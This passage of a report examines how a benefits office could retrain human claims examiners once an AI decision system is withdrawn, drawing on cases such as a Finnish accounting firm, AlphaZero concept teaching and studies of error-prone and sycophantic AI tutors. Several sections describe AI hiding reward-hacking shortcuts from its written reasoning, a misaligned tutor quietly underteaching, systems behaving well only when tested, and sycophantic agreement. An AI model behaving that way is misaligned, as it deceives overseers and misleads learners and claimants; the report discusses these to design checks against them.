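| Computer network technician | Learning to diagnose faults | Shorten most of it, if trainees have equipment to practise on |
| Claims examiner | Learning the rules, then deciding real claims under supervision | Shorten the first part and some of the second |
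| Air traffic controller | Medical clearance and supervised practice | Save perhaps a tenth of the total |
| Child protection worker | Supervised visits and judgements about families | Prepare recruits for visits, but not replace them |
| Intelligence analyst | Security clearance, then learning the subject | Help mainly after clearance |
| Diplomat or senior regulator | Building relationships and a reputation | Save little time |

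Technical jobs near the top of the table can still take a long time. The FAA's own technicians maintain radar and other air traffic equipment, which is fairly close to the work the Digital Tutor taught. FAA's *The Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026* says these technicians take two years on average to complete initial training and certifications. A good AI tutor might shorten the fault-finding lessons considerably, but it wouldn't make an instructor available to certify them any sooner.

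Trust also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A colleague can usually call back to correct a telephone adviser's wrong answer. A controller's mistake can kill people within minutes, so a supervisor has to be ready to take over immediately. Claims examiners fall between the two. A wrong refusal can leave a sick person without income for months, but a supervisor can read the decision before it goes out and doesn't have to be in the room while the recruit writes it. One examiner can therefore check several recruits' work in a day, so supervising more than two people should be easier in a benefits office than in a control tower.

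The office can also grant signing authority in stages, as the FAA does when it certifies controllers one position at a time. Recruits might first qualify on claims with complete records and one clear medical condition, which they can learn to handle mostly through teaching. They would then begin reducing the backlog while the few experienced examiners concentrated on supervising harder cases. Managers would have to reserve some of the recruits' hours each week for harder claims so that they don't get stuck on the easy ones.

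## Whether the system's knowledge can be recovered

An office with no experienced examiners may still have the system that decided its claims, or at least the files, manuals and logs it left behind. Recruits could try to learn the work from these. Scientific American described accountants who had forgotten their routines. They had to do something similar after their firm dropped the software that had handled part of their job in 2015. Their skills were clearly recovering about two years later, but much of the help had come from the old software and its supplier.

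### A Finnish firm that dropped its accounting software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm, which they call by the pseudonym AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounts of many other companies. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper, which draws on more interviews, dates its use from 2008 to 2015.

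The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its working life, a process called depreciation. A Finnish company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another in its tax return. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

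The accountants hardly had to think when they used the software. They entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its developers updated it when the law changed. A help function explained the reasoning behind each calculation, but the accountants rarely opened it because the results were so reliable.

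In 2015, managers moved all the firm's accounting to a single new system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They had asked for certain features, but not for the steps they didn't know the old program did automatically. "We kind of did not even know it," one accountant said of those steps.

One of those steps allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The people planning the change had left it out because they thought it was a luxury feature. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. According to the 2018 paper, the allocations had been missing for two years. The firm had to pay the software's supplier to trace the differences and correct the tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

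AccComp had tried to avoid losing this knowledge by making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and training the others. But the others didn't have to attend outside courses, and one recalled tuning out of the internal ones because the software would apply any new rule anyway. The accountant who knew the rules was unhappy about the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

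The evidence comes from a handful of people. Only three of those interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and the 2023 paper reports four who had lost skill themselves. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so she had never learned the skill. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the change. The missing allocations are firmer evidence than the accountants' impressions of their own ability, because outsiders noticed the errors.

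### What the firm's recovery relied on

The accountants used every source they could find. Some were independent, so the firm could have used and checked them even if the software and its supplier were gone.

| What the accountants used | Independent of the old software? |
|---|---|
| Tax law, regulations and professional literature | Yes |
| Chamber of commerce courses | Yes |
| Colleagues in other departments | Yes, if they had learnt the rules elsewhere |
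| Workshops on example cases | Only if people could check the answers without the software |
| New manuals that the accountants wrote | Partly, because they drew on both kinds of source |
| The software's own manual | No |
| The software's tax forms, copied into spreadsheets | No |
| Past client records stored in the old program | No |
| The supplier's consultants | No |

The accountants worked backwards from the copied forms and stored records. They took a past client's figures, tried to calculate the depreciation themselves, and compared their answer with the program's. They solved some of the simpler cases this way, and learned from the courses and regulations why the answers were right.

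AccComp needed both kinds of help with the most damaging error. Clients and tax officials, who didn't depend on the software, noticed the problem. The accountants couldn't fix it, so the supplier's consultants did, using a spreadsheet. They didn't need the program to be running at AccComp, but the firm could call on them only because the supplier was still in business and willing to help.

AccComp had chosen to withdraw a sound system, which is the easiest situation for a rebuild. If the supplier had collapsed, the firm would have lost the consultants, and if the software had been faulty, the accountants would have learned its mistakes from the stored records. AccComp had good reason to trust those records, because the tax office had accepted its reports for years. A benefits office would have less reason to trust old decisions that nobody had appealed, since many claimants don't know when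 a decision is wrong.

The firm also had people to learn from. The head of the accounting centre was highly proficient in fixed assets and was surprised to find that the staff weren't. Other Finnish companies still did the work by hand, so the profession and its courses still existed outside the firm. A benefits office may not have this outside help, because it may be the only employer in the country that does its kind of work.

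### Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The accountants could work backwards from the software's results because it followed rules that people had written. An AI system that has learnt from data has no such rules to reconstruct, so researchers have to look for its knowledge in its internal workings. The best evidence that people can learn this kind of knowledge comes from AlphaZero, the chess program that Kim and colleagues use as an example of a possible teacher. AlphaZero learnt by playing against itself, without studying human games.

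Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. The stronger version had presumably learnt something that the weaker one hadn't.

AlphaZero converts every position into a long list of numbers, *z*. It also looks ahead along many possible lines of play before choosing one. Schut and colleagues compared the line it chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a second list of numbers, *v*, that would give the chosen line the higher score at each step:

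*v* · *z*(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A list *v* that passes this test represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. For plans that aim to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also favoured lists with mostly zero entries, to remove irrelevant information.

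This produced many candidate concepts. To find the ones useful for teaching, the researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then played better in new positions of the same kind. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts matched patterns in human games at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

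The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first looked for the best move in a set of puzzles. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
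| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because four people are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so the grandmasters may have learnt only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked for stranger moves.

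Even if the gain is real, chess is an unusually favourable case. Its rules don't change, and every game has a result, so researchers know that AlphaZero plays better than any human. They can therefore reasonably mark a grandmaster's move correct when it matches AlphaZero's. If a recruit's decision matched the claims system's, that would show only that the two agreed, not that the decision was right.

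The pupils were also exceptional. A world champion can look at four examples and work out what they have in common. A new recruit shown four claims and the system's decisions on them would probably not know which of the hundreds of details in each file mattered.

The method also requires access that a benefits office might not have. Schut and colleagues could read AlphaZero's internal numbers, see the lines of play it had rejected and run earlier versions of it. An office that rents an AI system from a supplier usually sees only what the system writes. Once the supplier switches the system off, the office can't examine anything beyond that writing.

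More capable systems may also be harder to learn from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early stages of processing, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the later stages, which contribute more to the program's strength. If a claims system worked the same way, its best judgements might be the hardest to express in an examiner's vocabulary.

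### How accurate AI-written documentation is

An office could also have an AI write a manual of how the system does its work. Much of the evidence on such documentation comes from old software in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that governments and banks still use. Their position is similar to the imagined office's, because the software does essential work, many of the people who wrote it have retired, and few documents explain it.

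AI can speed up the task. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) reports that AI made the analysis of 3.4 million lines of old code about 3.2 to 3.3 times as fast. But the resulting manual still has to be accurate to be useful.

In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026) checked AI-written summaries of code against ones written by people with at least 15 years' experience of such systems. The code came from a sample credit-card program that Amazon publishes. The experts found 22 of 30 summaries acceptable and said the other eight needed correction or rejection. The paper mentions 100 pieces of code but reports results for only 30.

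The faulty summaries mostly left things out. Three omitted what the program did when a file caused an error, three omitted branches that applied only in unusual cases, and two described the checks on incoming data incompletely. One summary described a section as one that "generates reports" but omitted that it produced three kinds of report, each with its own rules for what to include. A recruit relying on that summary could make the same kind of mistake as AccComp's accountants, who left out a step because they didn't know about it.

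Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the summaries, and current models would probably do better. But the code was a public demonstration program, and real government code, with decades of undocumented changes, may be harder to summarize.

Colombo and colleagues wanted to know which summaries an organisation could trust without having an expert read them. They scored each summary on the model's confidence in its own wording and on an AI reviewer's estimate of how much of the code the summary covered. The experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries with high scores and none of the three with low scores. Such scores would let an office concentrate its experts' time on the doubtful summaries.

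However, at a rate of one bad summary in 17, about 59 of every 1,000 summaries the office accepted unread would be bad. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be below 1% or above 25%. Colombo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't catch a mistake that all the AI models share. An office would be especially likely to miss such mistakes if it used the replaced system's own model both to write the manual and to check it.

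A recruit needs to know what the code means in practice as well as what it does. *LLM Assisted Retro Documentation for Legacy COBOL Applications in Banking* describes a large project at BNP Paribas, a French bank. A single language model described the code most accurately, while several models working together were better at capturing what it meant for the business. A manual for the benefits office might correctly say that the program rejects a claim if a certain field is blank, without explaining that the field records a medical examination the claimant has a right to request.

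A wrong manual may do more harm to an AI tutor's lessons than a missing one. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation made language models worse at understanding code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do the same harm. A tutor given a false rule could teach it to every recruit, whereas a tutor with no information about the rule might leave a gap in the lesson. *Reversa* therefore proposes letting people trace each statement in AI-written documentation back to the code and check it.

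### Why a system's explanation may not match what it does

An expert who doubts the manual for a COBOL system can read the program. An office whose claims were decided by a language model can't do that, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The office might ask the model for its reasons, but the model would generate words that fit the request, as it does with any other text. Its answer could give a sensible reason for the decision that isn't the real one.

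Suppose the system refuses the former soldier's lung claim with a letter saying that the unit's records don't place the soldier at the base. Even if that is true, the system might have refused the claim because the medical report came from a small clinic whose earlier reports had often accompanied failed claims. A recruit who read the letter would learn a reasonable rule about unit records but would never discover the bias against the clinic.

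Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model gives and how it actually reaches its decisions. Developers often reward a model for good results, which it can sometimes get through shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. If developers penalize the model for shortcuts it admits to in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them. Similarly, an office that rewarded its claims system for giving reasons that auditors liked could get better reasons without getting better decisions.

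The office can test an explanation by changing one fact and running the claim again. If the system still refuses the claim after the office adds the missing unit records, their absence wasn't the only reason. If it approves the claim after the office changes only the clinic's name, the clinic affected the decision. The tests are imperfect because a system may have several reasons at once, and a misaligned system might recognize that it is being tested. But they compare the system's explanation with its behavior, and the office can run them only while the system is still running.

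### Getting experts to pass on what they know

Experienced people also struggle to explain what they do, because much of their knowledge is tacit. An office can easily lose that knowledge when they leave, even if they have written thorough handover notes.

An AI interviewer could draw out an examiner's knowledge by discussing cases instead of asking for general rules. It could show the examiner an old claim, ask for a decision, and then change the facts. If the examiner would accept two comrades' letters and a photograph as proof that a soldier was at a base, the AI could remove the photograph and ask again. It could then say that the comrades had written their letters together. The examiner might realize only then that the letters had been convincing because they came from people who hadn't spoken for years.

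An AI could conduct hundreds of these interviews cheaply and choose claims that examiners had disagreed on. But a language model is good at supplying a plausible reason that a tired expert will accept. The examiner should therefore explain each decision before the AI suggests any wording, and the office should keep the recording as well as the AI's summary.

To measure how much the interviews have captured, the office could give the notes to somebody from another department, then have that person and the original examiner separately decide the same 50 new claims. Where their decisions differ, either the notes have missed something or the reader has misunderstood them. The interviewer can then ask the examiner to explain the difference.

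Interviews will still miss things that experts do without noticing. The makers of the Navy's Digital Tutor recorded experts while they taught, which can capture some of these things because experts have to respond to students' mistakes that they might never have thought to mention. An office could similarly record examiners correcting trainees' draft decisions. AccComp's most knowledgeable accountant left soon after the firm dropped its software, which suggests making such recordings early.

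### What to record while the system still runs

The office's first job is to find out everything the system does, including the steps that nobody has asked it about. It could have people process some claims from start to finish without the system and compare every result, including the final decision, which records changed, which letters went out and which other agencies received a notice. At AccComp, this comparison would probably have exposed the missing allocations before the old software was gone.

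The trial should last long enough to include work that happens only once a year, such as adjusting payments for inflation. A trial of a few weeks in spring could show perfect agreement and still miss a step that the system performs every December.

A random sample of claims can also miss rare steps. If a step applies to one claim in 1,000, a sample of 200 claims has an 18% chance of including it. The office would need about 3,000 claims for a 95% chance. The office would do better to deliberately pick unusual claims, such as ones with unreadable files, contradictory dates or a claimant who died during the process. Colombo and colleagues' results suggest that AI-written manuals are weakest on such cases.

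Software engineers already have a way to make such comparisons more informative. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a method for translating COBOL programs that generates test cases and reduces each failure to a small example. An office could test its manual in a similar way. People would decide invented claims using only the manual and compare their decisions with the system's. When the decisions differed, they would simplify the claim until they found the fact responsible. They would then have to decide whether the manual or the system was wrong.

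For each real decision, the office should save the complete file as the system received it, the system's instructions, the model version, the reasons the system gave and the outcome of any appeal. It should also record whether a person or the AI made the decision. Recruits need the original file to practise on the claim, and the appeal outcome to see whether a court later overturned the decision.

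The records have to remain readable after the system is gone. AccComp's accountants could still open past clients' records in the old program, but an office that loses access to its supplier's software could lose everything stored in it. The office can avoid this by saving copies in ordinary formats on its own machines. It also needs to save the results of the changed-fact tests, because they show how the system responded to details that its letters may never have mentioned.

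An office that plans its withdrawal can do much of this in the final year. But if its supplier fails suddenly, the office will have only what it has already saved, so it needs to keep these records from the day the system starts deciding claims.

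## Whether trainees can catch a bad teacher

An office that has kept good records may still want an AI tutor to teach recruits from them, and the tutor may get some things wrong. The evidence suggests that recruits usually can't spot these errors themselves, so the office probably can't rely on them to make up for a tutor it doesn't fully trust. In the most relevant experiment, learners had a textbook, a search engine and a cash incentive, but still reported only about 15% of the mistakes researchers had planted in a chatbot's answers.

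### Three faults in a tutor

A tutor makes an honest error when it gets the subject wrong. It might tell recruits that only an official unit record can prove a soldier was at a base, although the regulations also accept other evidence.

A tutor may also tend to agree with the learner, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Such a tutor states the rule correctly at first, then changes its answer when a recruit insists that only official records count.

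A misaligned tutor that aimed to keep payments down might state every rule accurately but spend very little time on the evidence that can get a claim approved when records are missing.

Any of these tutors could produce an examiner who wrongly refuses the former soldier's lung claim, but the office would have to look for each kind of fault in a different place. Honest errors can turn up anywhere. Sycophancy appears only when a recruit states a mistaken view, and a misaligned tutor may teach badly mainly where nobody is likely to check.

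Accidental errors can be rare. In the British trial of Google's supervised maths tutor, reviewers found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. No More Marking, an assessment company, estimates that a pupil who used the chatbot in every maths lesson might meet about 12 errors in a year. At the trial's error rate, a recruit who exchanged 200 messages a day with a tutor for 80 days would meet about 22. Human supervisors removed errors in the trial, so it couldn't show how the errors would have affected pupils' understanding.

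Other tutors do much worse, especially at noticing a learner's mistakes. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) examined 1,170 classroom responses from Google's Gemini, which was watching children's screens as they solved programming puzzles. There was a mistake in 555 of these cases, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two-thirds. It told one child that some blocks of code were nested correctly when they weren't. Reading a screen is probably harder for an AI than reading a typed claim decision, so a tutor in the office might miss a smaller share of mistakes.

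*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from wrong explanations that sound convincing. The obvious errors waste time, though a student who notices one and works out the right answer may learn from it. The convincing explanations do more damage because they teach students false ideas with no sign that anything is wrong. A chatbot can also make learners doubt a sound task. In a case from *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot repeatedly failed to fix faulty code and then told the student that the code had no fault.

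### Why beginners miss mistakes

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus by using it.

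Participants reported about 15% of the chatbot's errors. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

Many participants checked an answer only if it clashed with something they already knew. An experienced examiner can catch errors this way, but a beginner knows too little to notice the clash. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, partly because it sounded confident. Participants who trusted it less were better at reporting its errors. The errors most hurt participants with little prior knowledge of statistics, and an office with no examiners would be hiring mainly beginners.

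The drop in accuracy shows what happens when a tutor is wrong about what a learner is practising. An ordinary tutor would be wrong less often, so the drop doesn't measure how much one would harm learning. The 15% may also slightly understate what people noticed, since some may have spotted an error without pressing the button.

An office could catch more of a tutor's errors by pooling these reports. If 25 recruits received the same wrong lesson, and each had an independent 15% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reported it would be 1 − 0.85²⁵, or about 98%. The real chance would be lower, because beginners tend to miss the same errors for the same reasons. A tutor that adapts to each recruit might also give the wrong lesson to only one of them. Even so, collecting reports takes little work, provided the office has someone who can tell a real error from a false alarm.

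Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests introducing chatbots only after students know the basics of a concept. The office could therefore start recruits on the statute, a human-written handbook, and old claims with settled answers, though this would take up some of the time the tutor was supposed to save.

Changing how the chatbot talks helps less. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes. Shorter answers helped learners spot logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but the effect on their learning was mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't show a recruit which answers to doubt, and it may discourage the recruit from using the tutor even when it is right.

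### Tutors that agree with the learner

Beginners are even less likely to notice when a tutor repeats their own mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, each containing four planted problems. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with a chatbot. They used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on the same language model, but the researchers instructed one to support whatever the student believed.

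Students who used the ordinary chatbot achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement. Those who used the agreeable one achieved about 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. Only the ordinary chatbot shifted students' wrong beliefs towards the truth.

Yet 71% of the students noticed no difference in how readily the chatbots agreed with them, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Several who did notice a difference blamed themselves for asking bad questions. But the students did think their programs had improved less with the agreeable chatbot. An office might therefore learn more by asking recruits how well their work is going than whether they like the tutor.

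The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately made one chatbot agree too much. They also encouraged students to state their beliefs, which gave it more to agree with. But ordinary AI tutors also agree too much. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which now have successors. A simulated student stated a misconception, the model responded, and the student pushed back. Each model then endorsed or blurred the misconception about 14% of the time.

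GPT-5.2 gave way most often when the student asked it to spare their feelings (18.1%) or cited notes or a teacher (16.8%). Claude gave way most often when the student defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't belong in the lesson (17.9%). Recruits would do all of these things without meaning any harm. One who had misunderstood a supervisor might tell the tutor, "My supervisor says we always need the unit log", and come away more certain of the mistake.

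A tutor that sticks to a correct answer when a student disagrees won't always convince the student. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one student rejected a correct explanation from the ordinary chatbot, then rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with them.

### Poor teaching that experts can miss

A tutor can get its facts right and still teach badly. *EduWild* (2026) analyses 900 real conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up with instructions. The chatbots failed to follow the teacher's plan or limits more often than they gave incorrect content. One explanation, from *PedRAG*, is that instructions at the start of a conversation lose their influence as it gets longer. Recruits would have trouble noticing these failures because they wouldn't know the teacher's plan.

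Teaching experts may not notice poor choices either. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of 2,000 invented learners. For each learner, the model planned five activities, chose settings such as difficulty and amount of guidance, and explained its choices. The researchers scored the choices against rules from learning theories. Then 31 graduate students with education degrees rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans and the eight highest-scoring ones without seeing the scores. They rated the two sets of plans about the same, at 4.46 and 4.39 out of 5.

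Either the raters had missed poor teaching or the score was a poor measure of it. The researchers then trained another model to score higher, and the results suggest that the score was at least partly at fault. On the 30 weak cases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the raters' average fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The scoring rules treated each activity separately, so a model could get the highest score by making the same choices five times in a row, which the new model did. The raters noticed the repetition. They may also have disliked the new model's vaguer descriptions, and it is unknown how much of the fall this explains.

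An office that tuned its tutor to a checklist could damage the tutor in the same way while the scores went up. The office also couldn't rely on the tutor's explanations of its own choices. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz cite an earlier audit in which models described sound teaching principles and then picked activities that contradicted them.

### Whether a tutor could mislead recruits on purpose

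These experiments show that learners are vulnerable to bad teaching, but none of them shows an AI tutor deliberately misteaching officials, and there is no known case of that. Where a chatbot misled people on purpose, researchers had told it to.

The best test of slow, hidden influence found very little. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation over the next eight weeks. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot throughout, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued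 against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Those effects were equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

Participants with the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If hidden bias in teaching worked like hidden political bias, an office would have little to fear from it.

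A tutor is better placed to shape trainees' skills than the chatbot in the experiment was to shape political opinions, though. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations in the altered group, and 40% of participants never encountered it, whereas a tutor for claims examiners talks about claims all day. Recruits also have no view yet on how much a comrade's letter should count, and they expect the tutor to change how they think.

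Participants who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, so rarity wasn't the only reason for the weak effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention has a much weaker effect than a sustained discussion. In a part of their experiment closer to tutoring, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to present either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That effect is still modest, but it came from one assigned task rather than months of lessons.

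A tutor's omissions might also be harder to notice than its arguments. Participants could sense that the chatbot was pushing a view, but a recruit who never hears about a type of evidence has nothing to be suspicious of.

However, a skill is easier to test than an opinion such as how much to support basic income, which has no correct answer. A claim often has a correct decision, and the office can check whether recruits reach it. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by repeating the same prompts over time. An office could test its tutor's lessons this way, although its auditors would need to know the subject well enough to notice what was missing.

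### A different AI as teacher or checker

Instead of learning from the replaced system, the office could buy a tutor from another company, or have another company's model check every lesson. This would help if the original supplier had failed. It should also reduce the threat from one system's hidden aims, since another company's model is less likely to have the same ones. It would protect much less against unintentional errors, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

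*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An office that picked the two best models available might therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

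A second model may also know too little law to be a useful checker. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, using 1,042 questions in ten areas, including administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right and the worst 57.7%. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct.

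The models in that test couldn't look anything up. A tutor with access to the office's regulations should do better, and it might share fewer errors with other models. But the regulations don't settle every claim, and for the rest the models would have to rely on what they learnt in training.

Suppose two AI tutors get the same 50 of 1,000 practice claims wrong, and each claim has four possible decisions. If their wrong answers were random, the tutors would disagree on about 33 of the 50, and the office would know to investigate. If their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, they would disagree on 20. At 90%, as might happen with two closely related models, they would disagree on only five, and the office would take the other 45 wrong answers as confirmed.

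Models are also poor judges of teaching. Kasneci and Kasneci had GPT-5.2 and Claude check the tutoring replies in their experiment. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own 322 failures and missed 200 of Claude's. Claude was much stricter, and when the two disagreed, the researchers nearly always decided that the tutor had given way. The researchers also rechecked 98 replies on which the two had agreed and found 10 failures that both had missed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that having several models vote on the quality of teaching made their ratings a worse guide to how much students learnt.

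A second model may also inherit the replaced system's faults directly, if its supplier trains it on the old system's decisions or on a manual that system wrote. The tutor would then teach those faults even though it comes from a different company.

A second model is still useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must then be wrong. An office with very few experts could have them review those cases, but it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that the models are right.

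### Which checks to trust most

The most reliable check is to test both the tutor and the recruits on claims whose answers the office already knows. People should have decided these claims before the AI arrived, and preferably courts later upheld their decisions. The office should keep the claims out of the tutor's reach until the test. If a tutor got all 300 of a random sample right, the office could be 95% confident that it would be wrong on fewer than 1% of similar claims.

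Cases with known answers can expose all three faults. A staff member can test for sycophancy by posing as a recruit and insisting on the wrong decision. The office can look for omissions by comparing the topics the tutor teaches with those in a handbook that predates the AI. A misaligned tutor might still recognize a test and behave well during it, so the recruits' results matter more than the tutor's. The main gap is in new law, because nobody has yet settled a claim under a rule that came into force last year.

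The next check is to use outside examiners, who can judge cases that no answer key covers. They might be retired staff, appeal judges or people from another agency that does similar work. They should decide the same unfamiliar claims as the recruits, without seeing the recruits' answers, and then compare reasons. This is better than asking them to approve the tutor's lessons, because the education graduates could tell little from a plan. The office will have few such people, and some may have learnt from the replaced system.

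Real outcomes are the hardest for a tutor to manipulate, but they arrive too late to be the main check. By the time an appeal judge overturns a decision, the recruit may have repeated the mistake dozens of times. Appeals also miss many wrong refusals, and people rarely appeal when an examiner wrongly approves their claim. The office can partly correct for this by having an experienced person redo a random sample of decisions, including approvals.

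A second model's review is the weakest evidence that a lesson is right. The office would probably still run this check first, because the model could read every lesson overnight for very little money.

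## What would have to exist independently

Sealed tests and outside examiners can protect recruits from a bad tutor, but only if the office still has them once the AI is gone. A training resource meets that condition if recruits could use it on a day when the replaced system is off and the office trusts nothing that system wrote.

The test is strict because nobody knows years ahead why a system will be withdrawn, so the office should prepare for the worst case. An office that withdraws a sound system for political reasons could safely use many things that fail the test. Text that the AI wrote passes only if people have checked it, and a tutor from another supplier fails if its makers trained it on the withdrawn system's decisions.

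An office would need seven resources to train recruits under these conditions.

| Resource | When it passes the test | What fails without it | How AI may help make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable law and procedure | People can follow it without the software | Recruits miss steps they don't know about | Draft the manual for people to check |
| Archive of human decisions and their outcomes | The office holds the full files and knows who decided each case | Recruits have no trustworthy examples | Scan and index the files |
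| Simulator that runs alone | It runs on the office's machines, with answers that people set | Recruits make their first mistakes on real claimants | Invent claim files and play the claimant |
| Exams and marking standards | People wrote the answers and can mark the papers | The office can't tell who is competent | Draft questions and spot inconsistent marks |
| Retained core able to teach | Its members decide whole claims without AI | Nobody can supervise recruits or settle new questions | Take over paperwork, but not decisions |
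| Funded posts with legal authority | Law and budget already provide for them | The office can't hire recruits or let them sign | Draft job descriptions |
| Fixed copy of a checked tutor | It runs offline, in the version that people tested | Teaching is slower and takes up the core's time | Write lessons and hints |

### The rules, the archive and the exams

Statutes pass the test because they are public text, but the office's own procedure may not. After ten years, the steps that follow a decision, such as notifying another agency or setting a review date, may exist only as settings in the software. The Finnish accounting firm had trouble with a step of this kind. A written procedure passes if someone who has never used the system can follow it from the arrival of a claim to the final letter. AI can write the first draft, but people have to check it and update it when the law changes.

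The archive also goes out of date as the law changes, so the office needs a steady supply of new claims that people decided without seeing the AI's answer, along with the results of any appeal or second review. AI can make the files easier to search. But if it also chooses which ones recruits study, it could give them a slanted view of the work even if every case is genuine, so recruits should see a random sample as well.

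An exam of claims with known answers also needs marking standards that explain what earns a pass and give examples of answers that barely pass or barely fail. AI can draft new versions of old questions, but the final exam should include some questions that no AI system has seen.

### How a regulator approves simulators

Airlines and flight schools can count simulator practice towards pilots' official training only if the regulator has approved the simulator. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026) describes how the FAA approves simulators in the United States.

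A team of inspectors and engineers usually spends three days testing a new flight simulator to confirm that it flies and handles on the ground like the real aircraft. The tests produce a master guide, which inspectors use as the benchmark for later results. They return for about a day every 12 to 36 months, depending on the simulator's record, and can shorten the interval to six months if the simulator performs badly. The owner must request a new evaluation after a significant change to the hardware or software.

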